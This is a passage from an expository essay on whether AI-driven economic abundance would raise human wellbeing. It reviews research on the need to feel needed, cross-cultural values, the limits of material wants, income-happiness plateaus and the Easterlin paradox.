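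Workers in this economy aren't poor. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and carry on as they used to. (The proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, so it might not hold if the zone had to compete with data centres for land and energy.) His case is a useful test because it separates having money from being needed. Someone who believes that income matters most should expect these workers to be at least as happy as today's. Restrepo worries that they would lose the recognition that their efforts improve other people's lives.

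One weakness is that hardly anyone is indispensable to the economy now. If a single accountant retires, output barely changes, and she probably knew this when she took the job. People who feel needed usually have someone particular in mind, such as a child, a patient or a colleague who can't finish without their help. A daughter would miss her father as much in Restrepo's economy as in this one. In a passage that candide-guevara (2025) quotes in *thoughts on machines of loving grace*, Amodei likewise says that meaning comes mostly from relationships, not economic labour, although he grants that people also want to accomplish things. Restrepo also notes that people may keep the supplementary jobs, and working in a hotel or on a stage can be meaningful even if growth doesn't depend on it.

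Still, relationships may not replace everything that a job provides. The psychologist Marie Jahoda listed several benefits of work besides pay, and some people know most of those who rely on them through work. Stevenson expects a "meaning gap" to grow unless societies give more honour to unpaid roles such as carer, mentor and neighbour, and she is fairly optimistic that they can. But respect is hard to create by policy, and people may suspect that these roles are a consolation prize if societies praise them only after the jobs have gone.

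Some writers fear a loss of agency as well as purpose. In *Does meaning require authorship?*, Gervet finds it easy to believe that AI will create abundance, but asks what role humanity would still play if AI also drove most of science, technology and the economy. A person could be busy, loved and well fed, and still mind that people no longer decide where the world is going.

Agency also includes bargaining power. Workers have it today because employers and governments suffer when workers strike. In the example above, a strike by half the workforce would cost the economy only half of one percent, so people would depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the computers or controlled the payments. A guaranteed income doesn't fix this by itself, since whoever grants it could cut it. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed measures that include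 public wealth funds. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Owning a share probably gives people more control than receiving a grant, if they can defend their ownership politically.

### If everyone's income tripled

We can compare the views by supposing that everyone's real income triples, which leaves the income ranking unchanged. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings.

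| View | Household below the minimum | Household well above it | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Large gain | Little change, unless the money buys rest, company or control | Wellbeing keeps rising with income far above the minimum |
| More income helps | Gain of 1.6 doublings | The same gain of 1.6 doublings | Countries that grow much richer become no happier |
| Status stays scarce | Gain from food and housing, none from rank | Little gain; positional goods cost about three times as much | Rank makes little difference to people who have enough |
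| People need to be needed | Gain in comfort and security | Gain if people still have useful work; loss of meaning if payments replace it | People with secure incomes and no job do as well as workers |

All four views predict that poor households would gain, so none of them gives a reason to oppose a guaranteed minimum, although the lost-work view gives a reason to care how people receive it. The views disagree about households that already have enough. The baseline view holds that people care little about rank, while the status view holds that they care a lot but can't all rise, so the two make almost the same prediction even for these households. Researchers therefore can't distinguish them by studying a whole country as it gets richer. A better test is a case in which someone's rank changes while their own income stays the same, such as when a neighbour wins the lottery. To test the lost-work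 view, researchers need to study people whose work and income don't change together, such as those who lose a job but keep most of their pay.

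## Do people want similar things once their needs are met?

Whether people want similar things once their needs are met depends on how broadly those things are defined. Two women may both want more time with their families, but one may mean Sunday lunch with her husband and the other a house shared with her parents, an aunt and six cousins. When researchers ask about broad aims, people on different continents give very similar answers. They agree much less about particular ways of living, and on some questions countries have moved further apart since the 1980s.

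### Agreement on broad values and needs

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used a questionnaire in which people rated 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). They then averaged the ratings within each of ten types of value. They used samples of adults from 13 nations, most broadly representative of a country or city, and checked the results against samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54.

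The adults ranked benevolence first, which means helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards people close to them. Self-direction, which resembles autonomy, tied for second with universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare. Security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and tradition followed in that order. Power, which includes wealth, came last, as it did among the teachers and the students.

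Schwartz and Bardi measured agreement between nations by correlating each nation's ratings with the average of the others. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations averaged 0.92 across the 13 nations, and the lowest was 0.80, in Chile.

The baseline view predicts something like this ranking, though the match isn't perfect. Benevolence is about treating people well, which differs from having people around, and sleep wasn't on the list. Status appears under two headings, power and achievement, because "achievement" in this questionnaire means meeting social standards and winning approval. Achievement came sixth among the adults and fourth among students, so people seem to value approval more than power.

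National averages also can't show how much people within a country agree. If half the people in every country valued family most and the other half valued adventure most, the averages would still match. Schwartz and Bardi didn't separate people who had enough to live on from people who didn't, so the agreement they found may have little to do with having their needs met.

Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the ranking is another reason for caution. They think societies teach people the values that keep groups working together and discourage the ones that get in the way. If so, power may come last because people have learned not to approve of wanting it. Someone can disapprove of ambition and still care how their income compares with a relative's. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who like to make a good impression don't give higher ratings, but that doesn't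 rule out the possibility that nearly everyone has learned not to approve of wanting power.

The main exception to the pattern was in Africa. Black African teachers and students, on average, rated conformity above everything else and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. The average correlation for students in the six African nations was 0.73, compared with at least 0.86 in every other region. Answers in some of these samples were unreliable, but the same order of values appeared in the other African samples.

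In *What Is Satisfying About Satisfying Events?*, Sheldon and colleagues (2001) asked students to describe the most satisfying event of a recent period and rate how far it had met each of ten candidate needs: autonomy, competence, relatedness, self-esteem, security, physical thriving, pleasure, self-actualization, popularity and luxury. The top four were consistently self-esteem and the three needs in self-determination theory, which are autonomy, competence and relatedness. Popularity and luxury were among the less important. The basic pattern was the same for American and South Korean students.

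Most of these students presumably had enough to eat, so they are closer to the people the convergence claim is about. Physical thriving also did poorly, but that is weak evidence against the importance of sleep, because few people would call a good night's sleep the most satisfying event of their month. The method is better at picking up high points than things people notice only when they lack them. The result also depends on which candidates were listed, and the ten didn't include, for example, a sense of having acted morally.

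*Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (Tay and Diener, 2011) used a much more varied sample of 60,865 people in 123 countries. The polling company Gallup interviewed them between 2005 and 2010. The study covered six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy. Across world regions, people who had met these needs reported higher wellbeing. Food and shelter had the strongest link with how people judged their lives, while social support and respect had the strongest links with good feelings.

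Meeting each need was linked with wellbeing largely regardless of whether the person had met the others. Hungry people with friends tended to feel better than hungry people without them. This is further evidence against a strict order of needs. It also makes "convergence" a slightly misleading word, because a guaranteed minimum changes which needs are still unmet but doesn't create new ones. The results are correlations, so some people may have friends because they are cheerful. The results also give respect a larger role than the baseline view does, if respect from people one knows counts as status.

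### How much money people want

Agreement on benevolence would offer little reassurance if people's material wants had no limit. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they wanted in their "absolutely ideal life". Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that the researchers worried people would name a modest sum because they pictured the long hours or crimes needed to get more. So they offered a choice of imaginary lotteries with equal chances of winning. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

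Someone with unlimited wants should always pick the top prize, but between 8 and 39 percent of people did, depending on the country. In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose 10 million dollars or less, and in India and Russia most chose 1 million or less. People who chose the top prize tended to be younger and to live in cities, and they valued power, success and independence more. A country's level of economic development made no difference to these answers, so the study provides no evidence that people's ideas of how much money is enough become more alike as countries get richer.

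The sums are modest only compared with billionaires' wealth. Quartz repeats the study's calculation that a million dollars comes to 25,000 dollars a year for a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78. Ten million is therefore 250,000 dollars a year, far more than a material minimum. The results support the idea that most people's wants have a limit, but a society could pay for everyone's minimum and still be a long way from that limit. People imagining a lottery win can also assume that their neighbours haven't won, whereas if everyone had ten million dollars, it would buy much less beachfront property.

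Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed American survey data covering 16 years and 11,865 people. Earlier researchers had used selected parts of these data to argue that new wants always replace satisfied ones. In the full data, most people had unfulfilled economic wants, but about a third reported none, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an account from the British research centre CUSP, the researchers say that journals resisted the paper because insatiable wants are a founding principle of economics. They say reviewers asked for very strong evidence against the principle but couldn't point to evidence for it.

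Even people who know what would make them happier don't always choose it. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which of two options they would choose and which would give them higher wellbeing. One pair was two jobs that differed only in hours and pay. The first paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep on a work night. The second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and left time for only about 6 hours of sleep.

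Across all the pairs, people usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, but the exceptions were systematic. Between the two jobs, more people chose the higher-paying one than expected it to make them happier. Besides expected happiness, sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status all helped explain people's choices. So some people knowingly give up happiness for other things, including status, regardless of how they rate power on a values questionnaire. However, the choices were hypothetical, and people may be wrong about what would make them happy.

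The example also shows why growth might not get people to sleep more. Suppose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. The second job pays 1.75 times as much as the first, a difference of about 0.81 doublings of income. If AI tripled both salaries, the ratio would still be 1.75 and the better-paid job would be just as tempting. A guaranteed payment of 20,000 dollars on top of either salary would lower the ratio to 1.6, or 0.68 doublings, so a few more people might choose the job that allows more sleep. If consumption stopped mattering above some ceiling, as the baseline view supposes, anyone who had reached it would choose that job.

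### Richer countries, more different lives

People's goals could also plausibly diverge once their needs are met. People who are struggling to eat all have the same goal, and those who no longer have to struggle can pursue different ones. Falk and Hermle (2018) make this argument about women and men in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*. They used a survey of about 80,000 people in 76 countries that measured patience, altruism, trust, and willingness to take risks, repay kindness and punish unkindness.

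For each country, Falk and Hermle calculated the gap between women and men on each of six preferences and combined the gaps into one index. The index had a correlation of 0.67 with the logarithm of output per person, so women and men differed more in richer countries. They also differed more where women had more equal standing, even among countries with similar output. Falk and Hermle argue that greater resources remove "the gender-neutral goal of subsistence" and leave room for women and men to pursue different ambitions.

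The gaps are small. The largest worldwide, in willingness to take risks, was 0.17 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen woman about 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Cerioli and Formozov, in *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences*, reproduced the main results but thought several choices of method should be re-examined. The economist Matthias Doepke told Scientific American, in *When Times Are Good, the Gender Gap Grows*, that the resource explanation probably can't account for the data on its own, and neither can the rival theory that equality makes the sexes more alike. Falk and Hermle also compared rich and poor countries at one time, rather than following countries as they became richer.

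Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, studied change over time using World Values Survey data from 406,185 respondents in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 values, they put every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how spread out the averages were. The spread increased for 27 of the 40 values, including by 141 percent for views on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 percent for views on whether children should learn obedience.

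Hong Kong and Canada make a useful comparison because both went from about 25,000 dollars per person in 2000 to about 50,000 in 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Over about the same period, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada.

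Most of the divergence came in the survey's earlier decades, and it has since slowed. Jackson and Medvedev also found that rich countries hold values more like those of other rich countries, and that neighbouring countries have become more alike. Many of the survey questions are about how other people should behave. A Pakistani and an Australian can disagree about divorce but both want a quiet house and their friends nearby, so the study doesn't refute the claim that people come to want similar things when it comes to sleep and company.

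It is harder to argue that everyone wants autonomy. The values that diverged most were those concerning individual freedom versus obedience to the group, and Schwartz and Bardi's African samples also differed from the rest on self-direction. Deci and Ryan's theory doesn't support the claim, because it is about what people need, regardless of what they say they want.

A theory by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart could reconcile some of these findings. He argued that people who grow up with economic security put less weight on obedience and more on self-expression and individual choice, which Christian Welzel, also a political scientist, calls "emancipative values". According to *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on national cultures, Welzel found these values rising in almost every nation he studied, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. Across 49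 nations, greater wealth predicted a later rise in these values, and the values also predicted later growth in wealth. Welzel had to estimate some early scores because many countries joined the survey late. *Emancipating Sexuality*, which uses the same survey, reports that the rise continued in the 2011–2014 round.

Countries' values can all move in the same direction and still diverge if some change faster than others, as happened with Hong Kong and Canada. They might converge again if the faster-changing countries slow down. However, Jackson and Medvedev doubt that wealth has the same effect everywhere, because the values that diverged most hardly changed on average in Asia and Africa.

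Even if Inglehart was right about every country, people wouldn't end up wanting the same life. People who value self-expression want to live in their own way, so two of them may have almost nothing else in common. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 rules for everyday behaviour, found that the rules have loosened over time but still differ from place to place. Looser rules also make it easier for neighbours to live differently.

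### Goals that everyone can reach at once

Supporters of the baseline view tend to welcome shared wants, because a society that knows what everyone wants can try to produce it. But this can satisfy everyone only if one person's success doesn't block another's. Suppose a town has ten households and five streets, with two houses for sale on each street.

| | All ten households want the same | Their wants differ |
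|---|---|---|
| Rest | All ten can have a good night's sleep | All ten can rest, some with a long night and others with an afternoon nap |
| A house in a favourite street | All want the same street: two succeed and eight fail | Two households prefer each street: all ten succeed |

Everyone wanting rest is harmless and even convenient, because the town can ban night-time lorries knowing that everyone will benefit. But when people want houses on the same street, they have to compete for them, and growth only raises the bids, as with the Van Gogh. A developer could replace the houses with a tower, though that might spoil what people liked about the street. A house there is a positional good, and the more people want one, the less growth can do for them.

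So what people want matters more than how similar their wants are. Schwartz and Bardi's ranking lends some support to the baseline view. Everyone can be loyal to their friends at the same time, and one person's loyalty makes it easier for the other to be loyal in return. Most people can also direct their own lives without stopping others from doing so. Power, which people rated last, requires someone else to be subject to it. If people mean what they say, the goals they care about most are ones that everyone can reach together. The respect in Tay and Diener's study is similar, because all the residents of a town can treat each other with respect, but they can't all be in the top tenth of incomes.

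Few goals are as clear-cut as the ones in the table. Some patients need care at three in the morning, and treating them can keep a nurse from sleeping. Nearly everyone can have friends, but two people who love the same woman can't both marry her. In these cases, people can all meet their broad need for care or company even though some of their particular goals conflict. Similarly, everyone can have a decent home even though only two of the ten households can live in the favourite street.

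Some of the evidence against the convergence claim is mildly good news for abundance, because people with different ideas of a good life are less likely to want the same house. But people compete for houses mainly with others in their own country, and Jackson and Medvedev found no general rise in disagreement within countries. So even if Canadians and Pakistanis now differ more in what they value, homes in Toronto may be no easier to buy.

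The difference between needs and particular goals also matters when choosing between cash and free services. Free services work well for clean water and vaccines, which nearly everyone wants in the same form. Housing is harder, because a government can safely assume that people want a warm, quiet home, but it doesn't know who wants to live near their mother. Cash lets people decide that for themselves, although they can't all live in the same place.

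## Does more income keep raising wellbeing?

Researchers disagree about whether extra income stops improving people's lives above some level, and whether it still helps when a whole country gets richer. If it keeps helping far above the material minimum, AI-driven abundance could improve lives much more than just guaranteeing that minimum would.

### The 75,000-dollar plateau

The best-known evidence for satiation comes from a 2010 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton, *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*. They analysed more than 450,000 answers Gallup collected from Americans in 2008 and 2009. Interviewers asked people to place their life on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible). They also asked yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether the person had felt a lot of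 enjoyment, worry or sadness.

Ladder scores kept rising with income. Households on 90,000 to 120,000 dollars a year scored 0.23 points higher than those on 60,000 to 90,000, and households above 120,000 scored another 0.23 points higher. Feelings also improved with income at first, but the two richest groups felt about the same. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that emotional wellbeing stopped improving at about 75,000 dollars a year.

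Even if this plateau is real, it is far above a material minimum. Only about a third of American households had incomes above 75,000 dollars in 2008, which is more than 100,000 dollars at today's prices. So a guarantee of food, housing and medicine would leave most people well below the income at which more money would stop improving their day-to-day wellbeing.

The same data give a strong reason to care about the poorest. Among people with incomes of at least 3,000 dollars a month, 19 percent of those without a headache and 38 percent of those with one reported worry or sadness. Among people with less than 1,000 dollars a month, the figures were 38 and 70 percent. A poor person without a headache was about as likely to report worry or sadness as a better-off person with one.

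People who had spent the day without any contact with friends or family had fewer good feelings than those who had some, and this gap was seven times as large as the gap between high- and low-income households. On the ladder, being alone mattered somewhat less than income. Kahneman and Deaton caution that company may look more important than it is because they measured company and feelings for the same day.

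### Why a second method found no plateau

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt. They answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", giving 1.7 million reports in total. Average feelings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income. The slope was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it, so there was no sign of a plateau.

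Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three concluded that Gallup's questions could detect unhappiness but couldn't distinguish between degrees of happiness. In the high-income groups, answers to the questions about good feelings averaged 89 percent of a perfect score, which left little room for higher scores.

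Suppose one person rates a typical day 60 out of 100 and another rates it 90. Both say yes when an interviewer asks whether they felt a lot of enjoyment. If more money raised their ratings to 70 and 95, both would still say yes, so the survey would show no gain, while the app would record both improvements.

This suggested that the plateau might exist only among unhappy people, so the three researchers looked for it in Killingsworth's data. They ranked people by average happiness within each income band, then compared people of the same rank across bands. For people at the 15th percentile, who were happier than only 15 percent of those with similar incomes, happiness rose steeply with income up to 100,000 dollars (a slope of 1.90). Above that, the slope was 0.34, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 below 100,000 dollars to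 1.21 above it. Among the happiest 30 percent, happiness rose faster above 100,000 dollars than below it.

The researchers suggest that money may be unable to relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement or clinical depression. That is plausible, but they compared unhappy rich people with other unhappy people who earned less, and didn't follow anyone through a pay rise. The result therefore doesn't show that an unhappy person on $100,000 would gain nothing from earning more.

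The reanalysis removed most of the evidence for a plateau, but it also found that income and mood were only weakly correlated (0.09). Median happiness differed by about 5 points out of 100 between households with incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. That income gap is about four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to roughly 1.2 points, and a tripling to about 2.

Killingsworth also asked people how far they felt in control of their lives. Adjusting for their answers shrank the association between income and momentary feelings by 74 percent. Trouble paying bills accounted for 38 percent of the association, though the two explanations overlap. These results fit the idea that extra income helps largely by giving people more control over their lives. People with higher incomes did, however, more often say they had too little time.

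High incomes don't guarantee security either. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey cited by CBS News, a third of people earning more than $150,000 were worried about making ends meet, a larger share than among those earning $40,000 to $150,000.

Income's link with daily mood is less certain than its link with life satisfaction. Killingsworth's sample wasn't representative, since half the participants were 33 or younger and only 36 percent were men. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites analyses of American time-use diaries and a large German survey that found no relation between income and daily happiness. But *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a July 2026 study of 33 European countries that used several graded questions about feelings instead of yes-or-no questions, found that emotional wellbeing was higher in richer countries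 and rose and fell with output per person within countries over time. This supports the idea that yes-or-no questions had hidden a real relation, though the study makes no claim about cause.

### The very rich

Few surveys include enough rich people to show whether wellbeing keeps rising at the highest incomes. Killingsworth later compared his participants' life satisfaction with answers from older studies of millionaires from several countries and people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. On a 7-point scale, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthy groups close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*. People earning about $100,000 averaged about 4.6, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024).

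The wellbeing gap between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times as large as the gap between middle- and low-income people. A logarithmic relation, in which each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, predicts something similar. If the three groups have incomes of $20,000, $75,000 and $5 million a year, the step from low to middle is 1.9 doublings and the step from middle to wealthy is 6.1, a little over three times as many. The second step also takes about ninety times as many dollars, so the larger gap doesn't mean that money matters more at the top.

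The evidence is thin, however. The Forbes group was only 49 people, surveyed in the 1980s. *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, describes them as only somewhat happier than average earners. Some of Killingsworth's larger gap may come from combining surveys that recruited people in different ways and in different decades. Nobody asked the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment. Killingsworth told CBS News that he couldn't say how much of the difference came from wealth and how much from income, or whether happiness levels off at some still higher point.

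Researchers have found no good evidence of a general ceiling on life satisfaction at any income they have studied. But AI would raise many people's incomes at once, so the more relevant evidence comes from countries whose economies grew.

### Growing countries and the Easterlin paradox

Across countries at a single point in time, income and wellbeing are strongly related. Clancy (2026), in *Economic growth and happiness*, found that the logarithm of output per person accounted for 62 percent of the variation in ladder scores across 147 countries in 2019. Each doubling of output per person was associated with a score about half a point higher. If the same relation held as countries grew, tripling output per person would raise a country's average score by about 0.8 points, which is a lot for a national average.

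The economist Richard Easterlin argued from 1974 onwards that more income does not keep raising wellbeing. In *Happiness and Economic Growth* (2013), he considers China the most striking case, because its real output per person quadrupled in two decades without any improvement in life satisfaction. O'Connor, who worked with Easterlin, adds Nigeria, where output per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while life satisfaction fell. In Brazil, output more than doubled, but satisfaction rose only modestly.

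A single country's history is weak evidence about whether income raises happiness, because many other things changed at the same time. A better test is whether happiness rises more in countries that grow faster. Easterlin and O'Connor ran this test in 2022 with data on up to 123 countries and found no statistically significant relation. Most countries did become happier over long periods, so the Easterlin paradox doesn't rule out rising national happiness.

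Much of the dispute is about how long a period to measure growth over. Nearly everyone accepts that happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. Suppose a country's life satisfaction falls from 6 to 5 in a deep slump, returns to 6 as the economy recovers, and stays there while output grows another 50%. A researcher whose surveys start before the slump would find a lot of growth and no gain in happiness, while one whose surveys start at the bottom would find that happiness rose by a point as the economy grew.

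Something like this happened in Eastern Europe after communism collapsed. In Slovenia, for example, surveys began too late to record any fall, so they show only the recovery. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore analyse 13 such countries separately. O'Connor recommends following countries for at least ten years and preferably through a full business cycle. Short-run and long-run results may differ because people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain (loss aversion), so a recession would reduce wellbeing more than an equally large boom would raise it.

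Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reject the Easterlin paradox. They find a relation of similar size between wellbeing and the logarithm of income among people in one country, between countries, and within countries over time, with no levelling off among richer countries. Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, again* attributes Easterlin's result to data that aren't comparable, such as surveys with four-point and ten-point answer scales. In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin replies that his critics mix short-term and long-term growth rates, which makes a flat relation look positive.

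The two sides agree more about the United States. Stevenson accepts that American wellbeing stagnated in the late twentieth century while incomes rose, and that the share of people who call themselves "not too happy" has grown since the early 1990s. She suspects this happened because much of the extra income went to people who were already rich, and because Americans came to spend less time together. Time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

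For a guaranteed minimum, it matters most whether growth helps poor countries, and the newest evidence on this conflicts. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, find that income raises happiness in low-income countries, both in comparisons between countries and over time, even after they account for health and social support. In rich countries, income has no significant effect once they account for those factors, and results for middle-income countries are mixed.

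This is close to what the baseline view predicts, but O'Connor disputes it. In Easterlin and O'Connor's 2022 data, the long-run relation between income and wellbeing was weaker in 71 less developed countries than in developed ones, and neither relation was statistically significant. O'Connor thinks the stronger link that Oparina and colleagues find in poor countries is short-run. If so, the idea that growth helps until people have enough is supported mostly by comparisons between rich and poor at one point in time.

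### What the estimates imply for AI-driven growth

According to O'Connor, the largest estimate in the 2022 study implies that a country's economy would have to grow one percentage point a year faster for about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point.

But the 100-year figure doesn't support the paradox, because one extra percentage point of growth raises income slowly. After a century, the country would be about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, which is 1.4 doublings. One point of happiness for 1.4 doublings is about 0.7 points per doubling, more than the half point that Clancy's comparison between countries suggests.

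The case for the paradox depends on the study's much smaller main estimates. *Does economic growth meaningfully improve well-being?* (Albinsky, 2022) converted them into points per doubling of income. The table lists them with the other figures and shows what each would imply if AI raised growth by ten percentage points a year.

| Estimate | Points per doubling | Years to gain one point with 1 extra percentage point of growth | Years with 10 extra points | Gain if income triples |
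|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest long-run estimate (O’Connor) | 0.7 | 100 | 10 | 1.1 points |
| Differences between countries (Clancy) | 0.5 | about 130 | about 13 | 0.8 |
| Main long-run estimate, Gallup data | 0.17 | about 420 | about 42 | 0.3 |
| Main long-run estimate, World Values Survey data | 0.07 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

If growth rose from 2 to 12 percent a year, which is within the range Amodei has suggested, average happiness would rise by a point within a decade on the largest estimate and in a century on the smallest. After a century of such growth, output per person would be more than 80,000 times as high as at the start. Nobody knows what life would be like in such an economy, so there is good reason not to take the last row literally.

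The estimates are also very imprecise. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares ways of raising wellbeing, replied to Albinsky that the smallest estimate is only a third of its standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.3 points per doubling to a gain of nearly 0.5. That range includes both no effect from growth and an effect almost as large as the comparison between countries suggests. Plant concluded that there probably isn't enough data to know whether the paradox is true, and Albinsky agreed.

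Small choices also change the results. When Albinsky reclassified India as an economy in transition from socialism, as Easterlin and O'Connor had done with China, the Gallup estimate rose from 0.17 to 0.3 points per doubling. It also rose to 0.3 when he used data up to 2020 instead of 2019. Plant thinks changes like these are mostly luck, because the estimates are so imprecise. Including the countries that left communism raises the figure to 0.4, but O'Connor has a good reason for leaving them out.

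Even with more data, it wouldn't be safe to apply these figures to AI-driven growth. China's fourfold growth in two decades was about 7 percent a year, and few countries have grown that fast for that long. If AI made growth much faster, the speed of change could itself do harm. Clancy found that countries whose growth had been one percentage point faster over the previous 15 years scored 0.06 points lower on the ladder than expected for their income. Growing one percentage point faster for 15 years should add about 0.11 points by making a country richer, so the shortfall would cancel about half of the gain. The pattern was weak, though, and it disappeared when growth was measured over shorter periods.

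The kind of growth also matters. In the past, most people received their share of growth as wages. If the gains from AI go mostly to a few firms at first, as Stevenson expects, average income will be a poor guide to how most households are doing. O'Connor reports that rising unemployment and cuts to the welfare state seem to have cancelled out a possible gain in happiness in China. A country that automated quickly and paid for a guaranteed minimum might avoid the cuts, but perhaps not the unemployment. But the medical advances that Amodei expects could make AI-driven growth improve wellbeing more than past growth did.

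### Why growth might not show up in happiness scores

Easterlin's main explanation was that people compare themselves with others, so a rise in everyone's income leaves most people no happier. He also thought people get used to what they have (hedonic adaptation), though less so with family and health than with possessions. If either explanation is right, AI-driven income growth would also do little to raise wellbeing.

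Other explanations give policy a larger role. O'Connor cites work by Mikucka and colleagues, who found that growth was more likely to come with rising happiness when income inequality was stable or falling and social trust did not decline. Some economists think the damage growth causes can even drive further growth, as people spend money to replace what they have lost. If traffic makes the street unsafe for children, for example, parents may pay for a garden or a sports club. Their spending raises output but leaves the children no better off than before the traffic. These explanations suggest that AI-driven growth could raise wellbeing if governments shared the gains and protected the things people enjoy for free.

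If growth doesn't make countries happier, something else must explain why rich countries are happier than poor ones. Easterlin argued that north-western Europe, which industrialised early, was also the first region to adopt employment protection and social safety nets, and that these policies made people happier without depending directly on output. He concluded that "full employment and safety net policies do increase happiness". This supports a guaranteed minimum, but the role of full employment is less encouraging for a society in which machines do most of the work.

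Some communities report high satisfaction with hardly any money. Galbraith and colleagues surveyed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities around the world for *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with limited incomes* (2024). Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, although most of the communities had estimated incomes below 1,000 dollars per person a year. In four of them the average was above 8, as high as in Scandinavia. This shows that people can be satisfied without a high cash income, but not that they can do without the material minimum, because people who grow or catch their food and build their own homes have more than their cash income suggests.

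Alternatively, growth may have made people better off without this showing up in surveys. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that people reinterpret the answer scale as conditions change. Suppose a woman rates her life at 6 in 1960. In 1965 she says 6 again, but adds that five years ago she was at 5. If her memory is right, her life has improved by a point, but her rating hasn't changed because she now judges her life more strictly. Under hedonic adaptation, by contrast, she would feel no better than before.

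Prati and Senik correct for this using old American surveys that asked about both the present and the past. On their corrected measure, Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, along with output, health, education and democracy. But the correction relies on memory, and people who believe in progress may remember the past as worse than it felt at the time. Even if the correction is right, it doesn't show that income caused the rise, because the other conditions improved too. O'Connor points out that scores have risen for long periods in many countries, so the scale doesn't force them to stay flat, though it could still hide part of a rise.

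The ladder question, by contrast, may overstate the effect of income on satisfaction. O'Connor cites evidence that it makes people think about wealth and power, which would tie their answers more closely to income. Clancy's estimate of half a point per doubling of income comes from ladder scores, so it may be too high for satisfaction in general.

### Meaning follows a different pattern

Income has much less to do with meaning than with life satisfaction. Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether they felt their life had an important purpose or meaning. According to Stevenson, the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that people in poor countries were more likely to say yes than people in rich ones, despite being much less satisfied with their lives. Religion seems to explain this, since the negative relation between income and meaning disappeared once Oishi and Diener accounted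 for how religious people were. Stevenson also finds little relation between a country's output and whether people had felt proud, bored or interested the day before.

A yes-or-no question about whether life has meaning may miss differences in how much meaning people find among those who say yes, just as Gallup's questions about mood did. Since 2024, Japan's government has asked people to rate their *ikigai*, a sense of what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes tend to report more ikigai, but income is much more weakly related to it than to life satisfaction. Volunteering and taking part in community life matter much more than income.

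Volunteering may give people a sense of purpose, or people who already have one may be more likely to volunteer. Either way, these results are evidence against expecting income to provide everything. Tripling people's income could make them more satisfied without giving them more purpose. A guaranteed minimum might do as little for meaning as extra income does, which is a problem for the baseline view. If either change led people to give up religious or community life, they could end up with less purpose than before.

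### What correlations can show about cause

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Money may make people happier, but cheerful people may also find it easier to get and keep well-paid jobs, and good health may raise both income and happiness. Killingsworth's result about control has the same problem, since feeling in control may help a person earn more. Across countries, competent government could make people both richer and more satisfied.

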